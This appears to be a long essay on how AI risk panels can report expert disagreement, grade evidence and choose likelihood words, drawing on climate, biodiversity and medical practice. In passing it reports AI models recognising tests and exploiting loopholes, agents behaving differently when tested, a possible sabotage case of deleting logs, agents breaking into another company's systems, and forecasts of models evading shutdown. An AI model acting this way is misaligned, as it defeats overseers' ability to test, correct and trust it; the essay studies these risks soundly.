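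Better forecasts of AI capabilities could make a finance ministry less certain about growth. The standard deviation of the pooled growth forecasts was 1.49 points overall but 1.98 points under rapid progress, so a ministry that learned rapid progress was coming would have reason to widen its range of expected growth.

### Facts that would change minds

Once a panel knows which part of an estimate accounts for the experts' disagreement, it can ask each expert what evidence would change their figure. Forecasters call a question whose answer would change an expert's estimate a *crux*. Whether scaling will keep working is a good candidate. The panel could ask whether the next tenfold increase in training compute will improve AI systems as much as the last one did, and experts who disagree about the answer could agree beforehand on how to test it.

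But a question can be central to a debate about a risk without being a crux for people's forecasts of that risk. Rosenberg and colleagues considered about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030 and found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities made little difference to participants' forecasts of catastrophe.

They ranked questions by how much a participant expected to learn, which depends on both the size of the change in their estimate and how likely that change is. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, a good question would have a 20% chance of a "yes" that lowers the estimate to about 6%, while a "no" would raise it to about 30%. The typical concerned participant's best question was about as informative as this example, and it was worth only about 5% of what the participant would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe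 will happen.

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar body will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The effect is small partly because the median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. A "yes" would raise that sceptic's forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to only 1%. Even two separate events by 2030 in which AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people would raise it only to 1.3%.

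A panel that writes "more research is needed" about a disagreement like this one overstates what research can resolve. It would do better to name the findings that would change each side's view and by how much, and to say when evidence that would change one side's view would not change the other's.

### Method and prior belief

Answers to one question in the study show a difference between the groups that no single fact would remove. The question concerned the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution that most people who had thought carefully about the problem would accept. If that happened, the median concerned participant's forecast of catastrophe would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

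The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, whether alarming or reassuring, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. They also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, has often led to the extinction of others, such as large mammals on most continents. Expert A and expert B could differ over propensity for the same reason, even if they have read all the same papers. A's 0.5 may rest on the theoretical argument about wrong goals and evading oversight, and B's 0.05 on years of systems that mostly followed instructions.

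The case for giving track record more weight than theory is that superforecasters have a track record and theorists of AI catastrophe can't have one. But most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how well that skill extends to forecasts about 2100. On at least one AI question, the superforecasters' record is poor, and worse than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament that the sceptics came from, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. That doesn't show that the theory of AI catastrophe is right, because the theory has several steps and each could be wrong.

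A panel has no neutral way to choose between these starting points, but it can state them in its report. A minister can use a statement such as "Members who expect AI systems to resist control give most weight to theoretical arguments, and members who don't give most weight to observed behaviour". The panel should also be careful about treating agreement within a group as extra evidence, because the members' views are not independent. For each group, the most informative question was whether their peers would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned.

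### What is left for values

Some disagreements remain even when people accept the same forecast. Suppose two officials agree that a medical AI system would save 1,000 lives a year, but that releasing it now instead of after five more years of safety work would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident in 2060 that kills 10 million people. Waiting would mean 5,000 deaths that the system could have prevented, but would avert 10,000 expected deaths from the accident. An official who counts a life in 2060 the same as a life today will wait. One who discounts future lives by 3% a year will value the lives lost by waiting at about 4,600 and the lives saved at about 3,700, and will release the system now. Experiments on the AI system will not resolve this disagreement, because the officials differ about how much future lives should count.

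Pure cases like this seem to be uncommon in the debate on catastrophic risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyse arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. They looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement. On existential risk, 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether society could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a scientific panel, and speakers often leave their values unspoken, so the models had to infer over 40% of the value premises. Still, the result fits what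 the sceptics told Rosenberg and colleagues, including one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Values matter more on other subjects. Koçak and colleagues compared the views of Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displacement will correct itself. These are causal questions, and a panel can commission research on them. The two also disagree about whether people harmed by a change that is good on average should get urgent help, which is for politicians to decide.

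Analysts can easily mistake a factual disagreement for a clash of values. Of six policies that Karger and colleagues described, economists expected a job guarantee to raise labour force participation the most, but only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. The gap may reflect different values, but it could equally reflect a factual disagreement that nobody asked about, such as whether the government could run the scheme well or how it would affect private employers.

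### Whether a panel can keep its own values out

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists' findings can be free of values, and the answer affects how a panel should write.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We ask for more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This is now called the argument from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. It applies to a sentence such as "current systems lack the capabilities" for loss of control. Governments will be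 unprepared if a panel publishes that sentence and it is wrong, but they may spend money on a danger that isn't there yet if the panel withholds it and it is true. A panel that publishes the sentence has implicitly weighed these two errors against each other.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He also pointed out that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. The minister's two safeguards, with thresholds of 5% and 0.05%, support this point. If a panel reports a probability of 1%, the minister can use it for both decisions, but calling the risk "established" or "not established" would be misleading for one of them. Jeffrey's view implies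 that panels should publish probabilities wherever they can defend them.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He would say that reporting 1% means accepting the hypothesis that 1% is the right figure, which also requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a panel can give a range and its confidence. Heather Douglas made a more serious objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that the choices start long before anyone calculates a probability. In her main case, research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide whether borderline tissue samples showed tumours. A stricter standard for identifying tumours produces more false negatives and fewer false positives. AI testers face the same choice when an agent deletes a log file and they have to classify the act as sabotage or clumsiness. The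 published rate that a panel reads already reflects those judgements. Douglas thought values could affect how much evidence someone demands, but could never substitute for evidence.

Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can hedge a finding until it is beyond reasonable doubt, which leaves no significant risk of error to weigh. A panel could replace "current systems lack the capabilities" with "no system tested before December 2025 completed all the steps", which is hard to dispute whatever one's politics. But hedged findings can become empty. "Anything from slow to extremely rapid" is also beyond reasonable doubt, yet it doesn't help a minister. Somebody has to decide how much precision to give up to reduce the risk of error, and that depends on what readers need the finding for.

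Jeffrey and Betz are convincing about how a panel should report its conclusions, and Douglas is convincing about the evidence that goes into them. A panel can follow all three by giving probabilities or carefully hedged statements instead of verdicts and, where it has to give a verdict, publishing the standard it used. For example, it could write, "We report a capability as absent only if two independent teams tried and failed to find it, because we consider false reassurance worse than a false alarm." A government that considers false alarms worse can then apply a different standard to the same test results.

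## Grading the strength of the evidence behind a claim

A panel giving a single verdict can explain its standard of evidence, but the writers of a report with hundreds of findings need a shared standard. Climate scientists, biodiversity researchers and doctors have each built a system for this. All three grade how well supported a finding is, so they deal mainly with confidence and only secondarily with likelihood.

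### The climate panel's confidence scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a scale from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). For each key finding, IPCC authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and grade the agreement as low, medium or high. The two grades put the finding in one of the nine cells of a grid.

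Authors then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence should rise with both grades, but there is no formula, and two teams may give the same cell different levels. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors must give a confidence level or a probability. If only one grade is the top one, they give a confidence level where they can, and otherwise print the two grades, as in "robust evidence, medium agreement". If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they print only the two grades. These instructions don't cover three of the nine cells, including medium evidence with medium agreement, where many findings about AI would fall.

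Each grade also needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors judged the evidence and the agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that group members write down their own judgements before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They also warn against reading a confidence level as a probability, such as taking "high confidence" to mean 80%.

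The test for stating a likelihood is stricter. Authors may call an outcome "likely" or "very unlikely" if statistics, models or structured expert judgement give them a probability, and they should have high or very high confidence in it. They can then omit the confidence level. In the boiler example, the colleague with 1,000 records could write just that a breakdown is "likely", but the plumber with ten records could not.

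The guidance is not quite consistent on this point. Mastrandrea and colleagues also write that a probability needs no stated confidence level *if* confidence is high or very high, which implies that authors may publish a probability held with lower confidence as long as they label it. Some have done so, as in the IPCC sentence that calls it "very unlikely", with medium confidence, that the average global temperature for 2016–2035 will be more than 1.5 °C above the average for 1850–1900. The looser reading is better for governments. If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 5%, a minister can use an estimate of 8% that rests on thin evidence, provided the panel says that the evidence is thin.

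Under the guidance, authors should also make a finding only as precise as their knowledge allows. If they know only the direction of a change, they should give their confidence in that direction, if they can, and explain why they don't expect the opposite. The UN panel's statement that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" is a finding of this kind. A climate author would also have had to state how good the evidence for the increase was.

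### How climate authors have applied the scale

In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues showed IPCC authors from the sixth round of reports seven combinations of evidence and agreement and asked what confidence level each deserved (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). On average, respondents gave higher levels for better evidence and more agreement, as the guidance intends, with somewhat more weight on evidence. But only 12% declined to give a level for limited evidence with low agreement, the one combination for which the guidance tells them to give none.

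Use of the guidance also varied by discipline. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. The first figure is rough because only 16 physical scientists answered. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" An AI panel would face the same difficulty, since much of its evidence on jobs and persuasion comes from social science.

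The most persistent complaint is that people confuse confidence with likelihood. Some IPCC authors treat the two scales as interchangeable, while others use confidence to judge the quality of a likelihood estimate. Kause and colleagues asked authors what range of probabilities they would give for "likely", which officially means 66% to 100%. Half gave a range within those limits when the word came with high confidence, but only 18% did when it came with medium confidence. With medium confidence, their ranges shifted towards 50%, although the official range is the same at every confidence level.

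If an author distrusts a study and lowers its 70% estimate to 60%, a reader who sees "medium confidence" may lower it again, counting the same doubt twice. A panel can avoid this by giving two ranges, with more confidence in the wider one because it is more likely to contain the true figure. For example, it might have high confidence that the chance of a loss is between 1% and 40%, but low confidence that it is between 5% and 15%. The minister would then know that the case for paying for the safeguard depends on the low-confidence range.

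Summaries also tend to leave out weak findings. In the IPCC's special reports of 2018 and 2019, confidence levels made up between 79% and 99% of the uncertainty terms in the summaries for policymakers, and the paired grades for evidence and agreement were almost absent. Findings with low grades were fairly common in the chapters but rare in the summaries, because space was short and authors expected governments to ask for what scientists know. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 statements with confidence levels from the sixth round of reports and left out "very low confidence" because almost no statements had that rating. An AI panel that filtered its findings this way would leave out loss of control, one of the main reasons governments consult it.

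The labels give readers information they can't get from the sentences alone. When Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels and asked three non-experts to guess which of four levels each statement had, the non-experts were right 36% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### The biodiversity panel's four boxes

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, or IPBES, reduces the nine cells to four and gives each a name.

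| Term | Evidence | Agreement | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well established | Robust | High | Several independent studies, or a thorough synthesis, that agree |
| Established but incomplete | Limited | High | A few studies that agree but don't quite answer the question |
| Unresolved | Robust | Low | Several independent studies that disagree |
| Inconclusive | Limited or none | Low | Suggestion or speculation |

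In its pollinator assessment, IPBES called it "well established" that wild bees on farmland become scarcer with distance from field margins and natural habitat. It used "established but incomplete" for the claim that many wild bees and butterflies have declined in north-west Europe and North America, and "unresolved" for the question of whether managed honey bees have changed which insects visit native plants.

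The last two boxes are the most useful for AI. An official who reads "low confidence" can't tell whether there are too few studies or plenty that conflict. Labeling the first case "inconclusive" and the second "unresolved" shows whether there is reason to fund new research or to find out why the existing studies disagree. The conflicting studies of AI and employment would be labeled "unresolved".

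Some of the advice that comes with the boxes would do harm in an AI report, though. IPBES tells authors to avoid "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where possible by rewording findings in terms of what is known. An author following this advice could replace "The effect of AI on total employment is unresolved" with "AI has changed some occupations (well established)", which is true but doesn't answer a labour ministry's question about total employment. The IPBES guide also calls a probability a "quantitative" assessment of confidence, which invites the same confusion as in the climate reports.

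### GRADE in medicine

Doctors have a more detailed procedure called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) published an overview of its current core version in the *BMJ*. Reviewers first specify the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome they are asking about. They then rate the certainty of the evidence from all the studies on that question together as high, moderate, low or very low.

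The starting grade depends on the design of the studies. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high, and other studies start at low. Reviewers can lower the grade for any of five reasons:

- flaws in the studies that could bias the result
- too little data for a precise estimate
- results that differ from study to study
- a mismatch between what researchers studied and the question ("indirectness")
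- signs that unfavourable results went unpublished

Reviewers can raise a rating for three reasons: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, or remaining biases that would all have hidden the effect rather than produced it. The review *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* applies the grading procedure. It covers only non-randomised studies, so every rating started at low, and two reviewers rated the evidence independently.

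Suppose a panel wants to know whether a chatbot helps novices plan a biological attack. It has one randomised trial, in which 40 students wrote plans for a harmless laboratory task, half of them with a chatbot that is now two years old. The evidence starts with a grade of high. The panel takes off one grade because 40 people are too few for a precise estimate. It takes off another for indirectness, because the students weren't attackers, the task was harmless and the chatbot is out of date. The final grade is low. A second panel might take off two grades for indirectness and arrive at very low. Both panels would record their reasons, so a reader could see that they differ only over how much indirectness matters.

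GRADE works well for questions like this one, about how much one thing changes another. It fits badly where the claim is that something exists or has happened, such as that a bank was robbed, because such a claim can be established without a randomised trial.

### What each kind of AI evidence can support

Most research on AI risk would start with a low rating under GRADE because it isn't randomised. A panel would learn little from this shared rating, since different kinds of AI evidence have different weaknesses.

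| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't support alone | How it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) | Comparisons between models on the same tasks | Performance in messier real work | Within months, as new models come out |
| Laboratory demonstrations | That a behaviour is possible | How often it occurs in ordinary use | The possibility lasts, but rates change with each model |
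| Controlled trials | That access to AI changed an outcome for the people studied | Effects on other people or of later models | Sometimes before publication |
| Incident records | That a harm has occurred | How common it is, since many victims don't report | The event stands, but counts soon date |
| Company reports | What a company saw on its own systems | What happens elsewhere | When products or safeguards change |
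| Trend extrapolation | Where a measure is heading if the trend holds | That the trend will hold, or what it means for harm | As soon as the trend breaks |
| Theory | What follows from stated assumptions | How probable the outcome is | Slowly, unless a real system contradicts an assumption |

Findings that AI systems can do something stay accurate much longer than findings that they can't. If a model passed a test of hacking skill in January, it's still safe to write in December that AI can pass that test, but if every model failed, a newer one may pass by summer. Including the date therefore matters most for negative findings, which are often the reassuring ones.

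Negative results are also weaker evidence of safety than they look. An AI agent that misbehaves in none of 300 tests could still have a true misbehaviour rate of 1%, because an agent with that rate has about a one in 20 chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If people use the agent a million times a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 incidents daily. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. If it recognises the tests and changes its behaviour, running more of them won't show how it behaves in use.

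Controlled trials are the best evidence in medicine partly because a drug stays the same. At the latest pace the UN panel reported, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle grows about sixfold in a year. If a trial of an AI system takes a year from the first participant to publication, it may measure the older system's effect accurately. But under GRADE, its evidence would be rated down one level for indirectness if the question is about systems on sale now.

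Extrapolating a trend avoids this delay, but small differences in the growth rate soon produce large differences in the forecast. A measure that doubles every seven months rises about 35-fold in three years, while one that doubles every four months rises 512-fold. A panel could reasonably have high confidence in a trend for the next six months and low confidence in it for the next three years. By contrast, the theoretical argument about wrong goals and evading oversight still applies when a new model comes out, but a minister can't use theory alone to determine whether the chance is 1% or 20%.

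### Two claims from the 2026 report

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to states are using AI tools to assist in cyberattacks. They also report that models in laboratories show behaviour that could undermine oversight, such as recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them. A hurried reader could easily infer the stronger claims that AI has made cyberattacks more damaging overall and that models in ordinary use would work against the people overseeing them. The table grades all four claims on the evidence of early 2026. These grades are defensible, but others are possible.

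| Claim | Climate scale | Biodiversity box |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks | Medium evidence, high agreement: high confidence | Established but incomplete |
| AI has made cyberattacks more damaging overall | Limited evidence, low agreement: no level | Inconclusive |
| Some models recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | Robust evidence, high agreement: high confidence | Well established |
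| Models in ordinary use would undermine oversight | Limited evidence, low agreement: no level | Inconclusive |

The evidence for the first claim comes from security analyses by AI companies. One careful grader would call it strong, because the companies can see what their customers type, several of them report the same thing, and a company has little reason to invent criminal use of its own product. Another would give it medium confidence, because outsiders can't inspect the accounts, every source is the same kind of organisation, and a company that announces it has caught hackers is also advertising its vigilance. The two graders disagree about what makes evidence independent. The first accepts reports from different companies, while the second wants a different kind of source, such as a police force or a victim.

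They might also grade the two parts of the claim separately, with high confidence for "criminals" and medium for "state-linked groups". This would be more accurate than one grade for the whole sentence, because a company can fairly easily see that somebody is using its chatbot to write malicious code but would find it much harder to establish that the person works for a government.

Other researchers can repeat the tests behind the third claim for as long as they have access to the model, so there is less to dispute. Careful graders would disagree about the step from the third claim to the fourth. A grader who thinks the laboratory set-ups resemble real work will see the tests as fairly direct evidence about ordinary use, while one who thinks researchers built those set-ups to provoke the behaviour will take off two grades for indirectness. Tests in more realistic settings might settle this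 disagreement, but more studies of the same kind won't.

The Hugging Face breach later changed the evidence for the fourth claim, because it happened in a real system. It supports high confidence that AI agents under evaluation can break into another company's systems, but it doesn't show how often they would do this. The UN panel gave two possible interpretations, neglected security or unintended goals, and these would lead to different grades for what the breach shows about oversight. A panel that had published its reasons in February could have quickly updated this one grade.

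### Asterisks as a simple grade

The 2026 report already puts an asterisk beside references to work from the AI industry, which includes anything published by an AI company and preprints whose authors come largely from such companies. If every reference behind a claim has an asterisk, readers can tell that the report cites no confirmation from outside the industry.

Marking company work with an asterisk takes little effort and no judgement about quality, so two people applying the rule should nearly always agree. But the asterisk shows only where a work comes from, so it goes on a careful company experiment with published data but not on a sloppy university study. Work by a university team that depends on a company for access to its model may also go unmarked, as may work by an advocacy group with its own reasons to find a risk large or small. The asterisk is best used as a prompt to look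 for the biases covered by GRADE's first reason for lowering a grade. Automatically taking off a grade would be a mistake, since companies hold nearly all the evidence on some questions, such as who misuses a chatbot.

### Proposals for grading, and objections to them

Recent proposals are clearer about the need for AI panels to grade evidence than about how to do it. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University brief, discusses the UN's AI panel alongside older scientific bodies. It recommends that such bodies develop new methods for handling evidence of unprecedented volume and variety, and that they draw on private companies' knowledge without creating conflicts of interest.

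The more detailed work is in climate science. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) argue that confidence levels in climate reports often rest on expert judgement but should come from a repeatable process. The group includes Michael Mastrandrea, who led the 2010 guidance. They propose basing the levels on systematic reviews, which use a published method to search for all the studies on a question, and they offer intermediate steps for questions without such a review. *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports* describes a similar effort to bring medicine's procedure into climate assessments, whose developers tested and revised it with IPCC authors. Both proposals suit questions about measured effects, such as whether a carbon tax cut emissions. An AI panel could use them to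 grade evidence on employment or from chatbot trials, but could hardly use them for loss of control.

A panel can save time by grading only its key findings, which matters because a systematic review can take longer than a model stays on the market. IPBES requires its confidence terms only for key findings and suggests 10 to 12 of these per chapter. The 2026 AI report has eight sections on risks, so the same rule would produce fewer than 100 grades. A writing team of more than 30 people could manage that number and revisit the grades when important new evidence appeared.

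Low grades may also give governments an excuse to do nothing. One of the authors whom Kause and colleagues surveyed complained that people often use uncertainty statements to dismiss the IPCC's findings altogether. This would be a bigger problem for AI, where the most serious risks would get the lowest grades. A panel can reduce it by reporting both the grade for the evidence and how bad the outcome would be, and keeping the two separate. Low confidence in an estimate of 8% means the true figure could be higher as well as lower, and the minister's safeguard may still be worth its 10 million. If the panel left out the grade, officials who later found out how thin the evidence was would have reason to distrust the rest of the report.

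A harder objection, drawn from the experience of climate authors, is that graders will apply any scale inconsistently and the labels will make the grading look more rigorous than it is. Training helps, and so does having two people grade each finding separately before they compare notes. The inconsistency that remains does less damage when the panel publishes its reasons with each grade, because a reader who thinks company reports deserve less trust, or laboratory tests more, can then change that one judgement and work out a different grade.

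## Choosing likelihood words and checking how readers understand them

Even a carefully graded finding can mislead if readers attach a different probability to its words than the writers did. In March 1951, American intelligence officers warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the writers had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

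Kent worried more about the misunderstanding among board members than about the one with the reader. This was the 29th estimate in the series, so the members might have been agreeing on phrases for months without agreeing on the likelihoods they meant. An AI panel that settles on "a serious risk" could have the same problem, and can find out in five minutes by having each member write down the probability they mean by it.

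Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the odds instead and used only five steps: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). Each had a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points either way. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions give language a false precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Experiments have since supported the poets' claim about readers.

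### Three official scales

Scientific bodies and governments now publish likelihood scales much like Kent's. The IPCC uses the scale in the 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues. American intelligence analysts must use the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Their British counterparts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

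| Climate panel (IPCC) | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
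| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% |

The scales use similar words for different probabilities. A 60% chance is "likely" for an American or British analyst and "about as likely as not" for a climate author. A 40% chance is "about as likely as not" on the climate scale, "unlikely" on the American one and "a realistic possibility" on the British one. Two allied governments with the same estimate could therefore publish sentences that seem to contradict each other. If an AI panel doesn't adopt a scale, its members will use their own, and the report will mix them.

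For AI, the low end of the scale matters most. "Very unlikely" on the climate scale covers 0% to 10%, so the minister can't tell from it which side of the 5% threshold a risk is on. The American scale happens to change terms at 5%. The British scale has no term for estimates between 5% and 10%.

Most of the climate ranges are also open-ended. "Likely" runs from 66% to 100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely" or "virtually certain", and calling an event with a 99.5% chance "likely" is correct but unhelpful. The range suits authors who are sure only that the chance is above 66%, but readers will usually assume they considered "very likely" and rejected it. "Unlikely" is worse, since it covers both a chance of three in ten and a chance of one in a million. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a specific range, such as 90–95%, to these terms when authors know enough to give one. They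 also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

The British yardstick has no term for exactly 50%, so analysts who need one must use other wording. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* allow this if analysts explain what the wording means, and an AI panel could adopt the same rule. It could also adopt the American rule against putting a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. The IPCC's "very unlikely", with medium confidence, would break that rule, but the rule is sensible because even IPCC authors often confuse confidence with likelihood.

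### How readers understand the climate scale

A scale at the front of a report helps only the people who look at it, and many will read a finding as a single sentence in a briefing. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how such readers interpret the terms. They paid 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them altered. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to mark the probability they thought the authors intended, and also marked the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

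One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range printed beside every likelihood term, with one group seeing the official range and the other a narrower one. The table below combines the two groups without printed ranges and, separately, the two groups with them.

| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
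|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, the volunteers' median reading of "very unlikely" was the same as that of "unlikely", and more than three times the official maximum. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. Access to the IPCC's table made little difference. For "very unlikely", 7.5% of those with access gave a range within the official limits, compared with 4.6% of those without.

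Several of the sentences were hard to parse, including one that called it "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. That could explain some of the odd answers, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, and two of the three "very unlikely" sentences had no double negative. Careless answers would also pull the results towards the middle, because a slider has far more room above 10% than below it. But carelessness is unlikely to explain a median of 33%, because a large share of the volunteers would have had to be guessing. Attitudes to climate change did not consistently explain the pattern either.

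The volunteers were not representative of any country's population, but later studies with broader samples found the same result. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the same researchers replicated the result in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes their international study, published in 2014, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

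Climate researchers worry about this mainly because it makes well-supported findings sound doubtful. A panel might call many of the gravest AI risks unlikely, and for those risks the same error makes the danger sound more probable than the panel thinks it is. Suppose a panel puts the chance of the 200 million loss at 3% and writes "very unlikely". The expected loss is 6 million, so the minister should not pay 10 million for the safeguard. A minister who reads the phrase as 33% will calculate an expected loss of 66 million and pay. Misreadings at the top of the scale matter much less, since someone who reads 95% as 86% underestimates the expected loss by only about a tenth.

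### Printing the range beside the word

The remedy with the best evidence is to put the numerical range beside the term every time it appears, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". In the 2009 experiment, printed ranges cut the share of best estimates that fell outside the official limits from 53% to 41%. In the international study, 27% of readings matched the scale in the group given the IPCC's table, compared with 40% in the group that saw the range in each sentence, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The gain was largest for the extreme terms. In Budescu's figures, the share of matching readings rose from about 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from about 19% to 37% for "very likely".

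Most readings were still wrong, even though the sentence gave the correct range. The measure is strict, since it counts a reader who puts "very likely" at 89% as having misunderstood the phrase, when that reader has understood it well enough in practice. But rounding can't explain a median of 17% for a phrase with "less than 10%" beside it. Some people evidently respond to the word and ignore the number.

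Readers notice how wide a range is. In 2009, volunteers who saw the official range for "very likely" gave ranges 23 percentage points wide, while those who saw a narrower range gave ranges 11 points wide. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest that authors narrow the printed range whenever the evidence allows. For example, one finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". This also solves the problem of open-ended ranges, because readers no longer have to guess whether "likely" includes 99%.

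Budescu would go further and change the scale to match how people already use the terms. Researchers asked American participants what the terms meant in daily use, derived new cut-off points from the answers, and then checked them against the responses of British and Australian readers. About 40% of those readers' interpretations matched the new scale, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Some of that gain arises because the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider, so more answers fall inside them. A panel that needs to distinguish a 2% risk from a 15% one would do better to keep the narrow range for "very unlikely" and print it, because the wider range covers both.

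The IPCC has been slow to act on any of this. As Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?*, by 2020 it had not updated its framework since 2010. An AI panel has no scale from earlier reports to stay consistent with, so it can adopt the better format from the start, which adds only a few characters per sentence.

### Other languages

International reports also need likelihood words that keep their meaning in translation. *Lost in translation?* compared how Chinese and British members of the public read the IPCC's likelihood terms. The British readings differed somewhat from the official meanings, while the Chinese readings differed much more and varied more from person to person. Even with accurate translations, Chinese and British officials could leave the same meeting with different ideas of the risk.

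Budescu reports that in the international study, printing the numerical range beside the term brought readers' interpretations in different languages closer together. The range also helps with translation, because a translator may not find an Arabic or Russian phrase that means "realistic possibility" in the British sense of 40% to just under 50%, but "40–50%" needs no equivalent. A panel should still have native speakers read the translated sentences and state the probability they take from them, because the word still has some influence on how people read the number.

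### Officials and experts misread the words too

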